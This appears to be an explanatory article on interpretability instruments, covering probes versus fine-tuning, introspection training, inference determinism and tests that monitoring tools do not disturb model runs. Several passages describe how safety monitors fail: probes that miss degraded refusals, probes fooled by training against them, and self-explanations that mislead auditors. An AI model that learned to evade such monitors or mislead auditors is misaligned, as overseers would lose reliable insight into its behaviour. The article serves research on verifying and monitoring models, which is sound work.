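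They also fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

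Vafa and colleagues meant this as a test of how the network learns. They reasoned that a network with a Newtonian model of the world should need only a few examples to generalize correctly to forces. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also used force fine-tuning to test learning, with 25 labels per orbit. A poor result is evidence that the network doesn't adapt easily to the new task, but it doesn't establish that the network contains no information about force.

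In February 2026, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the planetary experiment and argued that fine-tuning had destroyed the physics it was supposed to find. They froze the network, copied the activation entering its tenth block, and trained a linear probe on it to predict the force at the next time step. This readout uses the same weights at every time step, because one that could change over time might partly compute the force itself. Internò and colleagues then tested it on 50 sets of orbits with physical parameters outside the training range:

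| Method | Network weights changed | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of activations | None | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Linear readout of the raw input | None | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Separate linear readout for each time step | None | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Nonlinear readout of activations | None | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | Last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
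| Full fine-tuning | All | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The most important control here applies the linear readout to the raw inputs. The readout does much worse without the network, so the network must have computed a good part of the conversion from positions to forces.

### What the fine-tuning did to the orbit predictor

Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Weights changed by less than 2% in the first five blocks and by about 10% in later blocks. They also compared activations using *centered kernel alignment*, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. The score stayed near 1 in the early blocks and fell below 0.2 in the most heavily modified ones.

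They also looked at the neurons whose weights had changed most. Among these neurons, the strongest correlation with a planet's speed or distance from its star fell by about 0.15, while the strongest correlation with mass barely changed. On Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if gravity pushed the planet away. The frozen readout also made some poor predictions, with a correlation of only about 0.4 on Venus and an error of about 70% on Uranus.

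The fine-tuning changed the activations under test, but calling this the "erasure" of physics seems too strong, because a fall of 0.15 in a correlation is only a partial loss. Some of that loss may also come from the narrow range of the fine-tuning data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Internò and colleagues trained the readout on orbits from the varied range used in pretraining, but the fine-tuning data, which followed the earlier experiment, contained only one star mass. Fine-tuning the network on the readout's training data would separate the two effects.

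The recovery of Newton's law is also only partial. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the frozen readout was 0.1/r² plus a sine term, where r is the distance to the star. Two other candidates had no 1/r² term.

A probe can recover a force from a network that doesn't use that force to predict orbits. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits and varied how many past positions each received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force fairly well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse fairly well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that the network given 100 positions continues a curve, as Kepler might have, and the one given two computes forces, as Newton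 would.

The force was therefore about 90% decodable in a network that seems to work by fitting ellipses. Internò and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, so it doesn't show that their network predicts orbits by computing forces. Their result does undermine the inference that a network lacks information because it predicts badly after fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues could still be right that the network lacks a general Newtonian model.

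### Fine-tuning that hides a failure

Internò and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on networks that predict the next state of a simulated fluid. The task was to read off the fluid's total internal energy in conditions absent from training. The table shows the average error:

| Method | Turbulent gas layer | Red supergiant | Supernova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, frozen network | 36.9% | 18.2% | 140.4% |
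| Nonlinear readout, frozen network | 37.2% | 19.1% | 125.5% |
| Linear readout of the raw input | 58.5% | 88.2% | 142.1% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 32.5% | 23.4% | 65.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.2% | 21.1% | 18.3% |

The networks predicted the supernova poorly, and the frozen readout did hardly better than a readout on the raw input. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18.3%, though with a reported spread of 18.5 points. Someone who saw only the 18.3% error might conclude that the original network understood supernovae, when the fine-tuning had probably taught it the task.

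In the other two simulations, fine-tuning and the frozen readouts gave similar results. So fine-tuning apparently damaged the information in the planetary experiment, supplied it in the supernova experiment, and made little difference in the rest. A researcher who sees only the score after fine-tuning can't tell which of these happened.

Symbolic regression recovered the energy law for the gas layer, giving 1.48 times the pressure where the true factor is 1.5. For the supergiant, it gave 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is pressure, ρ is density and v is the gas's radial velocity. Internò and colleagues treat the second term as a correction for convection and note that it has the right units. The matching units are weak support, because internal energy excludes the kinetic energy of bulk motion and the term may just be correlated with something else.

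They also give a theoretical reason to expect the readout to work when the network predicts well:

readout error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + a small term for the length of the time step

Here ε is the network's prediction error, Var(x) is the variance of the physical states, and K measures how quickly the quantity's rate of change varies from one state to another. C₁ and C₂ are constants. If K is large, as it can be for gravity near a star, the bound allows a large readout error even when the network predicts perfectly.

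### What a linear readout can miss

The main objection to a frozen linear readout is that it may miss information the network stores nonlinearly. A low score can mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple, as Barez and colleagues note. Suppose the possible activations are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and we want to know whether the two numbers have the same sign. No linear classifier gets more than three of the four right, but multiplying the numbers gives the answer every time.

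*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes on a transformer trained on Othello game records were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones. When researchers instead probed for whether a stone belonged to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose to 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whether it belongs to that player and whose turn it is, just as the sign of a product depends on the signs of its two factors. The survey also lists language models that represent days of the week as a circle and numbers as a spiral.

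A nonlinear probe can find some of this information without changing the network's weights or disturbing its run. Internò and colleagues group nonlinear probes with "invasive" methods, but the risk here is that the reading may reflect the probe's own computation. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) demonstrates this by removing the linear trace of a material's composition from a network's activations and then trying to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe correctly found nothing, but a powerful nonlinear one reached an R² of 0.68–0.95 by reconstructing the composition from what remained.

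Researchers disagree about the remedy: according to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want the simplest possible probe, so that success is due to the network, while others want the most powerful one, so as not to underestimate the information in the network. Using both with a control seems better than choosing one. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe recovered information in five of ten cases that the logit lens had missed, while a control task showed that six other apparent successes were due to the probe itself.

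Nonlinear storage probably doesn't explain the supernova result, because the nonlinear readout of the frozen network still had an error of 125.5%. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) reports a similar check on an image model that represented intense physical events poorly. More powerful probes did not remove the problem, so the information in the model's representations was probably poor.

### Teaching a model to explain itself

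Fine-tuning a model to report on itself raises a further question, namely which model the reports describe. The training examples come from the original model, but the training changes its behaviour. In a June 2026 study, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, measured whether the resulting explanations fit the old behaviour or the new. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and multiple-choice questions with a hint:

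1. They recorded the model's answer to each question with the hint and without it.
2. From these two answers, they wrote an explanation stating whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.
3. They trained the model to produce these explanations, with a penalty for changing its ordinary answers.
4. They recorded the trained model's answers in the same way and compared its explanations with both the old and the new behaviour.

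The training loss was:

loss = cross-entropy on the explanations + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

Behaviour changed even with the penalty. The current model gave the same pair of answers as the original on about 86% of training examples, compared with about 54% without the penalty (λ = 0).

On held-out questions, the model trained with the penalty gave explanations that matched its new behaviour 88% of the time and its old behaviour 78.5% of the time, although every training label came from the old behaviour. When the two behaviours required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of people in online anecdotes and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

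One possible explanation is that the new behaviour was easier to predict. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the new behaviour. It matched only 78.5% of them, so the model with the new behaviour did have an advantage in explaining itself.

The training seems to have created much of the link between behaviour and explanation. Before training, the model gave correct explanations in only 14–18% of cases, even with examples in its prompt. Guo and colleagues patched activations at many layers and positions and measured how each patch affected the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.20 in the original model, 0.53 after training without the penalty and 0.89 after training with it. The trained model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the original could explain its own behaviour.

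The link also held for behaviour that the model learned from other data. Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about a made-up science, without giving it any explanations of the answers. It correctly explained 90.5% of its answers.

The conditions that produce the link are less clear. In one experiment, it appeared only when the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour at least about 70% of the time. But raising the learning rate widened the model's advantage in explaining its new behaviour, even though it made the model drift further from its original behaviour. LoRA adapters changed behaviour less than full fine-tuning did, but showed the advantage only at ranks of 96 or more. Each model learned to explain just one kind of behaviour, so the result may not carry over to open-ended questions about a model's reasons.

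A developer who plans to deploy the trained model needs explanations that follow its new behaviour. Those same explanations can mislead an auditor of the original model, mostly in cases where training changed the behaviour. The auditor could put the explanation training in an adapter and switch the adapter off for ordinary questions, which would preserve the original behaviour. The explanations would then have to match that behaviour, and the 78.5% above suggests that they may not.

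### Readings after further training

A probe fitted before fine-tuning may keep working while the model's behaviour changes. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied such probes, unchanged, to models during and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Of 40 runs tracked step by step, 22 ended with weaker refusals. The activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so a monitor could recognise a dangerous request without detecting that the model had become more willing to help with it.

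Rewarding a network for an instrument's reading trains it to change that reading, whether or not its behaviour improves. The instrument can therefore stop being informative even if it remains read-only in every run. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful answers after such training, even though the activations for harmful and harmless answers were still separable.

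## How to test that an instrument disturbs nothing

An instrument that only copies activations should leave the run unchanged, but the software around it may not. A hook can write where it was meant to read, and a server may switch to different code as soon as someone attaches one. Testing for this takes six steps:

1. Trace the data flow and look for any path from the instrument back into the run.
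2. Run the model twice without the instrument and measure how much the two runs differ. This difference is the *noise floor*.
3. Feed the model a fixed text with the instrument on and off, and compare activations, cached keys and values, and logits.
4. Let the model generate freely with the instrument on and off, and compare the texts.
5. Plant a small, known disturbance and check that the comparisons detect it.
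6. Repeat on varied inputs, including long texts, busy servers and inputs that set off the instrument's alarm.

Tracing the data flow means listing everything the instrument writes and finding out what reads it. Common problems include hooks that return a value, reader tokens that stay in the cache and alarms that restart generation. If none of these outputs can affect the network's computation, a layer-by-layer argument like the one for one-way readers can prove that the design is read-only. But the code may not match the design, so the other steps test the running system.

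Even large disturbances can go unnoticed without such tests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that Anthropic disclosed in its serving software. For weeks, the bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

### Why identical runs can differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart:

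- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 is about 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 gives 1, because each addition to 1 is too small to reach the next number

GPU programs, called *kernels*, split long sums among many processor cores. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that thread scheduling is usually not the cause. The same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time, and a language model's forward pass usually contains no sums whose order depends on which core finishes first. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes such sums as uncommon.

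The more important cause is that kernels adapt to the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together. When a large batch keeps every core busy, one core can compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts and combine them. A user's activations can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

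Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

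### How well deterministic modes work

Serving engines such as SGLang have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 trials per test produced up to 18 different outputs in SGLang's ordinary mode and only one in its deterministic mode.

A September 2026 study used a stricter test. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete logit vectors bit by bit while varying how the server handled the same text. They changed the batch, split prompts into chunks, and reused cached text from an earlier request. They also compared *prefill*, which processes many known tokens together, with *decode*, which processes one new token at a time. The table shows how many pairs of logit vectors matched exactly:

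| Engine and mode | Model | Batch | Chunks | Prefill and decode | Reused text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama-3.1-8B | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama-3.1-8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Llama-3.1-8B | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| vLLM, default | Gemma-3-4B | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma-3-4B | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
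| SGLang, deterministic | Gemma-3-4B | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |

The deterministic rows use one of two attention backends that Qin and colleagues tested. With the other, SGLang matched every pair on Llama, but both engines still had mismatches on Gemma. The noise floor therefore has to be measured on the model in question, even in a mode called deterministic. Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, that matched all 5,488 pairs across seven models. They proved most of its design correct by machine, because passing a finite set of tests doesn't guarantee a match in other cases.

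Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic kernels took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers, compared with 26 seconds for ordinary vLLM. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 56% when one of 11 requests required deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. The slowdown matters less for an occasional test than for a public service.

The hardware and software also have to stay the same. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one device normally repeats its results, but two types of GPU may use different kernels. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still give different results.

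Yuan and colleagues ran the same models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, again taking the most likely token at each step. In BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, compared with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A researcher who ran the model with a probe on one machine and without it on another could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the probe.

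Testing twice is probably best. The first test uses a fixed batch and deterministic kernels, so the noise floor should be zero and even one changed bit is evidence of a disturbance. The second test runs under production settings, which have a higher noise floor, but it covers the kernels that process users' requests.

### Comparing runs on fixed text

If the model reads the same recorded text with and without the instrument, any difference between the two runs has to come from the instrument, its software or noise. Free generation is a poor place to start because one changed token gives the two runs different texts.

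Recording activations requires a hook, so a baseline run that records them already has an instrument attached. A tester can first compare KV caches and logits with no hook in the baseline run, because the cache can be copied after the pass has finished and the engine computes the logits anyway. The tester can then add the same simple recorder to both runs to compare activations directly.

The place where the runs first differ helps identify the cause. Suppose a hook reads the output of layer 12. If the runs match up to that layer and differ from layer 13 onward, the hook is probably writing to the activation. If they already differ in the first layer, a different batch size or number format is a more likely cause. The comparison should also continue for some tokens after the instrument finishes, because anything it left in the cache affects only later tokens.

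The recorded text should go through the model the same way as in real use. In default vLLM, prefill and decode gave identical logits for only 53 of 384 pairs on Llama. To test an instrument that will monitor generation, the tester should therefore feed in the recorded answer one token at a time in both runs.

Free generation then tests what fixed text leaves out, such as sampling, stopping and the handling of the cache between turns. Both runs need the same random seed, and the result to record is the position of the first token that differs. The size of the disturbance is harder to judge from the text. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, rounding alone changed the choice from "know" to "have". One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Where one token is far more probable than the rest, a much larger disturbance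 could leave the output unchanged.

### Changes that come with the tool

Attaching an instrument often changes how the software runs the whole model.

Fast kernels such as FlashAttention don't store the attention weights, so a tool that needs them has to recompute them or use another kernel. Recomputing them separately leaves the original result unchanged, but a replacement kernel may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result through rounding. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) uses a modified kernel that saves the larger weights. This kernel lengthened the average time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recomputing the weights.

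Serving engines save time by recording the sequence of GPU operations once, as a *CUDA graph*, and replaying it. Ordinary PyTorch hooks don't run during a replay, so Khatri's library and the recipe in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) require the engine to run without graphs. By default, *vLLM Hook v1* instead includes its own recording step in the graph.

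Running without graphs is much slower. Blum and colleagues measured the effect of steering one layer with two research libraries that run without them. Compared with plain vLLM, the average time between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, but only 1.2% with their own graph-compatible system. The values the model computes may also change, because engines pad batches to fixed sizes for graphs, and reading an intermediate value can split an otherwise fused operation. Without steering, the output of Blum and colleagues' system matched plain vLLM token for token, which is reassuring, though activations can differ slightly even when the tokens match.

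An instrument can affect the run through the memory it uses, even if no later layer reads its output. In one of Blum and colleagues' tests, a set of sparse autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. Unloading them let the server process about 50 requests at once instead of 35. Since batch size affects rounding, autoencoders that only read copies of activations could still slightly change the originals.

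Some research libraries rewrite a model's weights to make it easier to analyse. TransformerLens 2 did this by default, but version 3, released in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user asks otherwise, according to a footnote in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). *Copy Suppression* (2023) notes that the rewriting changes the model's internal components but not its output probabilities.

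Suppose the activation (2, 1) in the two-number network comes from a normalised vector (1, 1), which the model multiplies by learned scales of 2 and 1. The output weights (1, −1) then give a gap of 1. The library can fold the scales into the output weights, which become (2, −1), and the gap is still 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. But the activation is now (1, 1), so a probe trained on the original activations would give a wrong reading, and comparing only the outputs would not reveal the error.

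A researcher may load a model in 32-bit precision to get cleaner readings, even though the deployed model uses 16-bit precision. The readings then come from a different computation than the deployed model's, because the two formats round numbers differently. For example, 1.00012 stays almost unchanged in the 32-bit format but becomes exactly 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format.

Some scripts switch off the KV cache and reprocess the whole text for every new token. This is mathematically equivalent to caching, but comparisons by Qin and colleagues suggest that the two methods would rarely agree bit for bit. In default vLLM, only 3 of 14 pairs matched when the engine reused cached text instead of recomputing it.

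A sham run can separate the effects of setting up the tool from those of the reading itself. The tester loads the tool with all its settings but gives it nothing to read. If the sham run differs from the plain run, the setup is responsible. If only the run with readings differs, the hook is probably responsible.

Khatri used a sham of this kind in a speed test on GPT-2, wrapping the model in the library with an empty list of probes. The sham run was 2.9% faster than the plain one, and one run with eight probes was 6.4% faster. The plain model's speed had a standard deviation of about 5% across repeats, so these differences are not good evidence that probes speed up a model, and Khatri did not claim any particular overhead.

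### Planting a known disturbance

A comparison may find no difference because it can't detect one. The tester might have compared the wrong file, rounded the numbers before subtracting them, or forgotten to switch the instrument on. The tester can rule this out with a *positive control*, which means planting a disturbance of known size and checking that the comparison detects it.

For a bit-level test, the disturbance should be as small as the number format allows. The next BF16 number above 2 is 2.015625. Changing the activation from (2, 1) to (2.015625, 1) raises the probability of "yes" from 0.731 to 0.734. Comparing activations should detect this at once, while comparing sampled tokens would take almost 1,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed choice.

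Karvonen and colleagues measured this kind of sensitivity for a different purpose, which was to check whether companies that serve open models run them as advertised. They use the fact that vLLM samples a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. A checker with the same weights and random seed can recreate the noise and compute:

score = (total for the checker's choice) − (total for the token the company returned)

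The score is zero if the two tokens match. In the two-number network, suppose the noise favours "no" by 0.8. With the native gap of 1, "yes" still wins by 0.2. With the altered activation (1.8, 1.1), the gap is only 0.7, so "no" wins. The checker then calculates that "no" should have lost by 0.2, so the score is 0.2.

Karvonen and colleagues established the noise floor by running each model correctly on different GPUs and in different software, then planted several faults. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they could reliably detect weights compressed to 4 bits, or a wrong seed, from 100 to 500 tokens. Compressing the KV cache to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Comparing activations was far more sensitive and revealed the 4-bit weights from two tokens.

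A high noise floor can hide a real disturbance. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the baseline mixed two types of GPU, the average score could not reliably detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When both sides of the comparison used the same hardware and software, it could detect that change within a few thousand tokens. Running this model in Hugging Face's Transformers library instead of vLLM also produced differences about as large as compressing the cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of the main baseline. If they had counted those differences as noise, they would have had to accept equally large disturbances.

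### How many comparisons are enough?

Small disturbances add up over a long answer. If an instrument has a 0.1% chance of changing the choice at each token, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one change in 1,000 tokens is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

The probability that a 100-token answer changes is only about 10%, so a tester who compares short answers could easily miss a disturbance that changes most long ones.

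Now suppose the tester compares 3,000 independent prompts and finds no divergence at all. The true rate per prompt could still be above zero. The largest rate p that would give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.1%

This is the 95% upper bound. A convenient approximation, the *rule of three*, is to divide 3 by the number of prompts.

The bound applies to prompts and answers like those in the test. If the answers in use are ten times as long, a rate of 0.1% per answer could become about 1%. The prompts also have to be independent. Sending the Feynman question 3,000 times would mostly test the same close choice at the 103rd token.

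On a busy server, some runs diverge even without the instrument, so the tester has to compare the divergence rates with and without it. Suppose 2 of 100 pairs diverge when neither run has the instrument, and 6 of 100 diverge when one run has it. An ordinary significance test finds no reliable difference, but a small enough study will almost always give that result. The 95% confidence interval for the change in rate runs from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 9, so it would be wrong to report that the instrument has no effect.

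An *equivalence test* requires evidence that the instrument is harmless. The tester first states a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large. The instrument passes only if the data rule this out. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the tolerance.

Suppose the tester runs plain pairs on one set of 3,000 prompts and instrumented pairs on another, and 60 plain pairs and 66 instrumented pairs diverge. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. The instrument passes if the tolerance is one point but fails if it is half a point. Because the outcome depends on the tolerance, the tester should choose the tolerance before seeing the results.

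No statistical formula can supply the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues suggest basing it on the deviation caused by a familiar change, such as using an 8-bit KV cache. That tolerance may be reasonable for a customer who wants good answers, but it is far too loose for a researcher who claims that every activation is unchanged.

### Two exact checks

When the noise floor is zero, the test can require exact equality. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, tested two models that process an image followed by a text prompt. Because earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, changing the prompt should not affect the activations at the image tokens. When the researchers swapped prompts, the largest change at those tokens was 0.0 at every layer they tested, in both models.

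They then put the prompt before the image. The same swap now changed the image activations by as much as 155.7, so the comparison could detect an influence. A subtler leak would have been a harder test. They also padded the prompts to a fixed length, since a change in length could alter which kernels ran and add rounding differences.

Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, describes an attention veto that stops tokens outside a marked span of text from reading the tokens inside it. Four self-tests check the veto on each of ten models, with between 0.5 and 120 billion parameters:

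- Replacing the marked text with other text of the same length leaves every activation outside it identical to the last bit.
- The attention weight from outside tokens to the marked text is exactly zero.
- On documents with no marked text, switching on the veto changes no bits.
- The model can answer eight out of eight questions about facts that appear only in the marked text without the veto, and none with it.

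The first test requires deterministic, batch-invariant execution. In the largest model, it also required every expert block to process every token, because the usual routing broke the exact match. The bit-level comparison is much stronger evidence than the eight questions. The questions show that the model would normally use the marked text, but a leak that let it answer a quarter of such questions would still produce no correct answers about 10% of the time.

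A developer could test a one-way reader in the same way, by replacing its tokens with others and requiring identical native activations. This would show that the reader's content has no influence. Both runs contain the same number of extra tokens, however, so the test would not detect an effect of the reader's presence. To detect that, the developer would also need to compare runs with and without the reader.

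### Six plausible numbers that were wrong

An instrument that passes all these tests did not change the run, but its reading may still be wrong. A spliced autoencoder with its error term added back passes even if its features are poor, and a replacement model can match every output of the original model through different mechanisms.

In a September 2026 paper, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six misleading measurements from a research programme on how models decide to refuse requests. Each produced a believable number instead of an error message:

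| Misleading result | What was wrong | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions for refusal seemed unrelated to moral content | The test could not detect moral content at that token | Known moral directions scored 0.40–0.47, below the random benchmark of 0.557 |
| One dimension with 32% of the variance seemed to contaminate Llama's decision token | The figure came from other tokens | Measuring the decision token itself |
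| No direction stood out from random ones in Qwen | One dimension with 59% of the variance dominated the random directions | The random benchmark was already 0.92 out of 1 |
| Components seemed to write three times as much towards refusal as the model really did | The calculation skipped a normalisation step | The parts added up to 3.05 times the true total |
| Inserted reasoning seemed able to cause refusals but never to reverse them | The harmful requests were already at the maximum refusal rate | The confidence interval had a width of zero |
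| Llama and OLMo seemed to differ by 1.03 in how one-sidedly they responded to harmful content | The measurement came after Llama had already decided | At an earlier layer, the difference was only 0.26 |

The first four results came from calculations on copied activations. They would have been just as misleading even if every activation in those runs had matched the native run exactly.

The normalisation error also went undetected because the check had no upper limit. OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The calculation left this out, so the parts summed to 305% of the total, which passed because the researchers required only at least 90%. They now require between 90% and 110%, and including the rescaling brought the sum to 99.99%.

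The result about inserted reasoning came from only seven harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B, and the model answered none of them. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate at which the model answers such requests is about 43% (an exact calculation gives 35%), so "never" was unjustified. When Reblitz-Richardson later inserted stronger arguments for complying, the model answered six out of ten.

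The main remedy is again a positive control, this time for the reading. The instrument should first detect something known to be present at the same layer and token. Reblitz-Richardson also recommends that every report of "no effect" state the smallest effect the measurement could have detected.

The evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and each failure was shown on only one or two of them. It also includes only the failures that someone caught. One error was caught only after publication. An earlier paper from the programme had reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but correcting for the size of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2.

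### What outsiders can test

People who see only a model's outputs can't switch its instruments on and off, but if the weights are public, they can run their own copy and compare outputs. Karvonen and colleagues tested several companies that serve Llama-3.1-8B this way, requesting the most likely token at each step and checking the answers against a trusted copy. With a shared random seed, the method also works on sampled text, and more than 98% of tokens normally match.

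A steering vector, a hidden instruction or a filter that resamples answers would probably reduce the match, but so would compressed weights or a software bug. Outsiders can therefore detect that the output has changed, but not whether an instrument changed it. They can't detect a read-only instrument, except perhaps by the delay it adds.

Without a shared seed, testers can measure how probable the returned text is under their own copy of the model. For some faults, this takes about 5 to 10 times as many samples as testing with a shared seed, and a company can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its average cross-entropy matched the original's. The probability test then did little better than chance, while the shared-seed test still worked.

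If the weights are secret, outsiders can only compare samples of text, for example from before and after a company introduces a monitor. Statistical tests can help judge whether the two sets come from the same distribution. But the tests may miss a small disturbance, and an unrelated update to the model could also cause a difference.

Companies could allow stronger checks by releasing *activation fingerprints*, which use a random projection to compress each activation to a few numbers. Anyone with the weights can recompute the fingerprints from the text and compare them. A match is good evidence that the right model processed that text, but the company could have produced the text another way and run the model on it afterwards.
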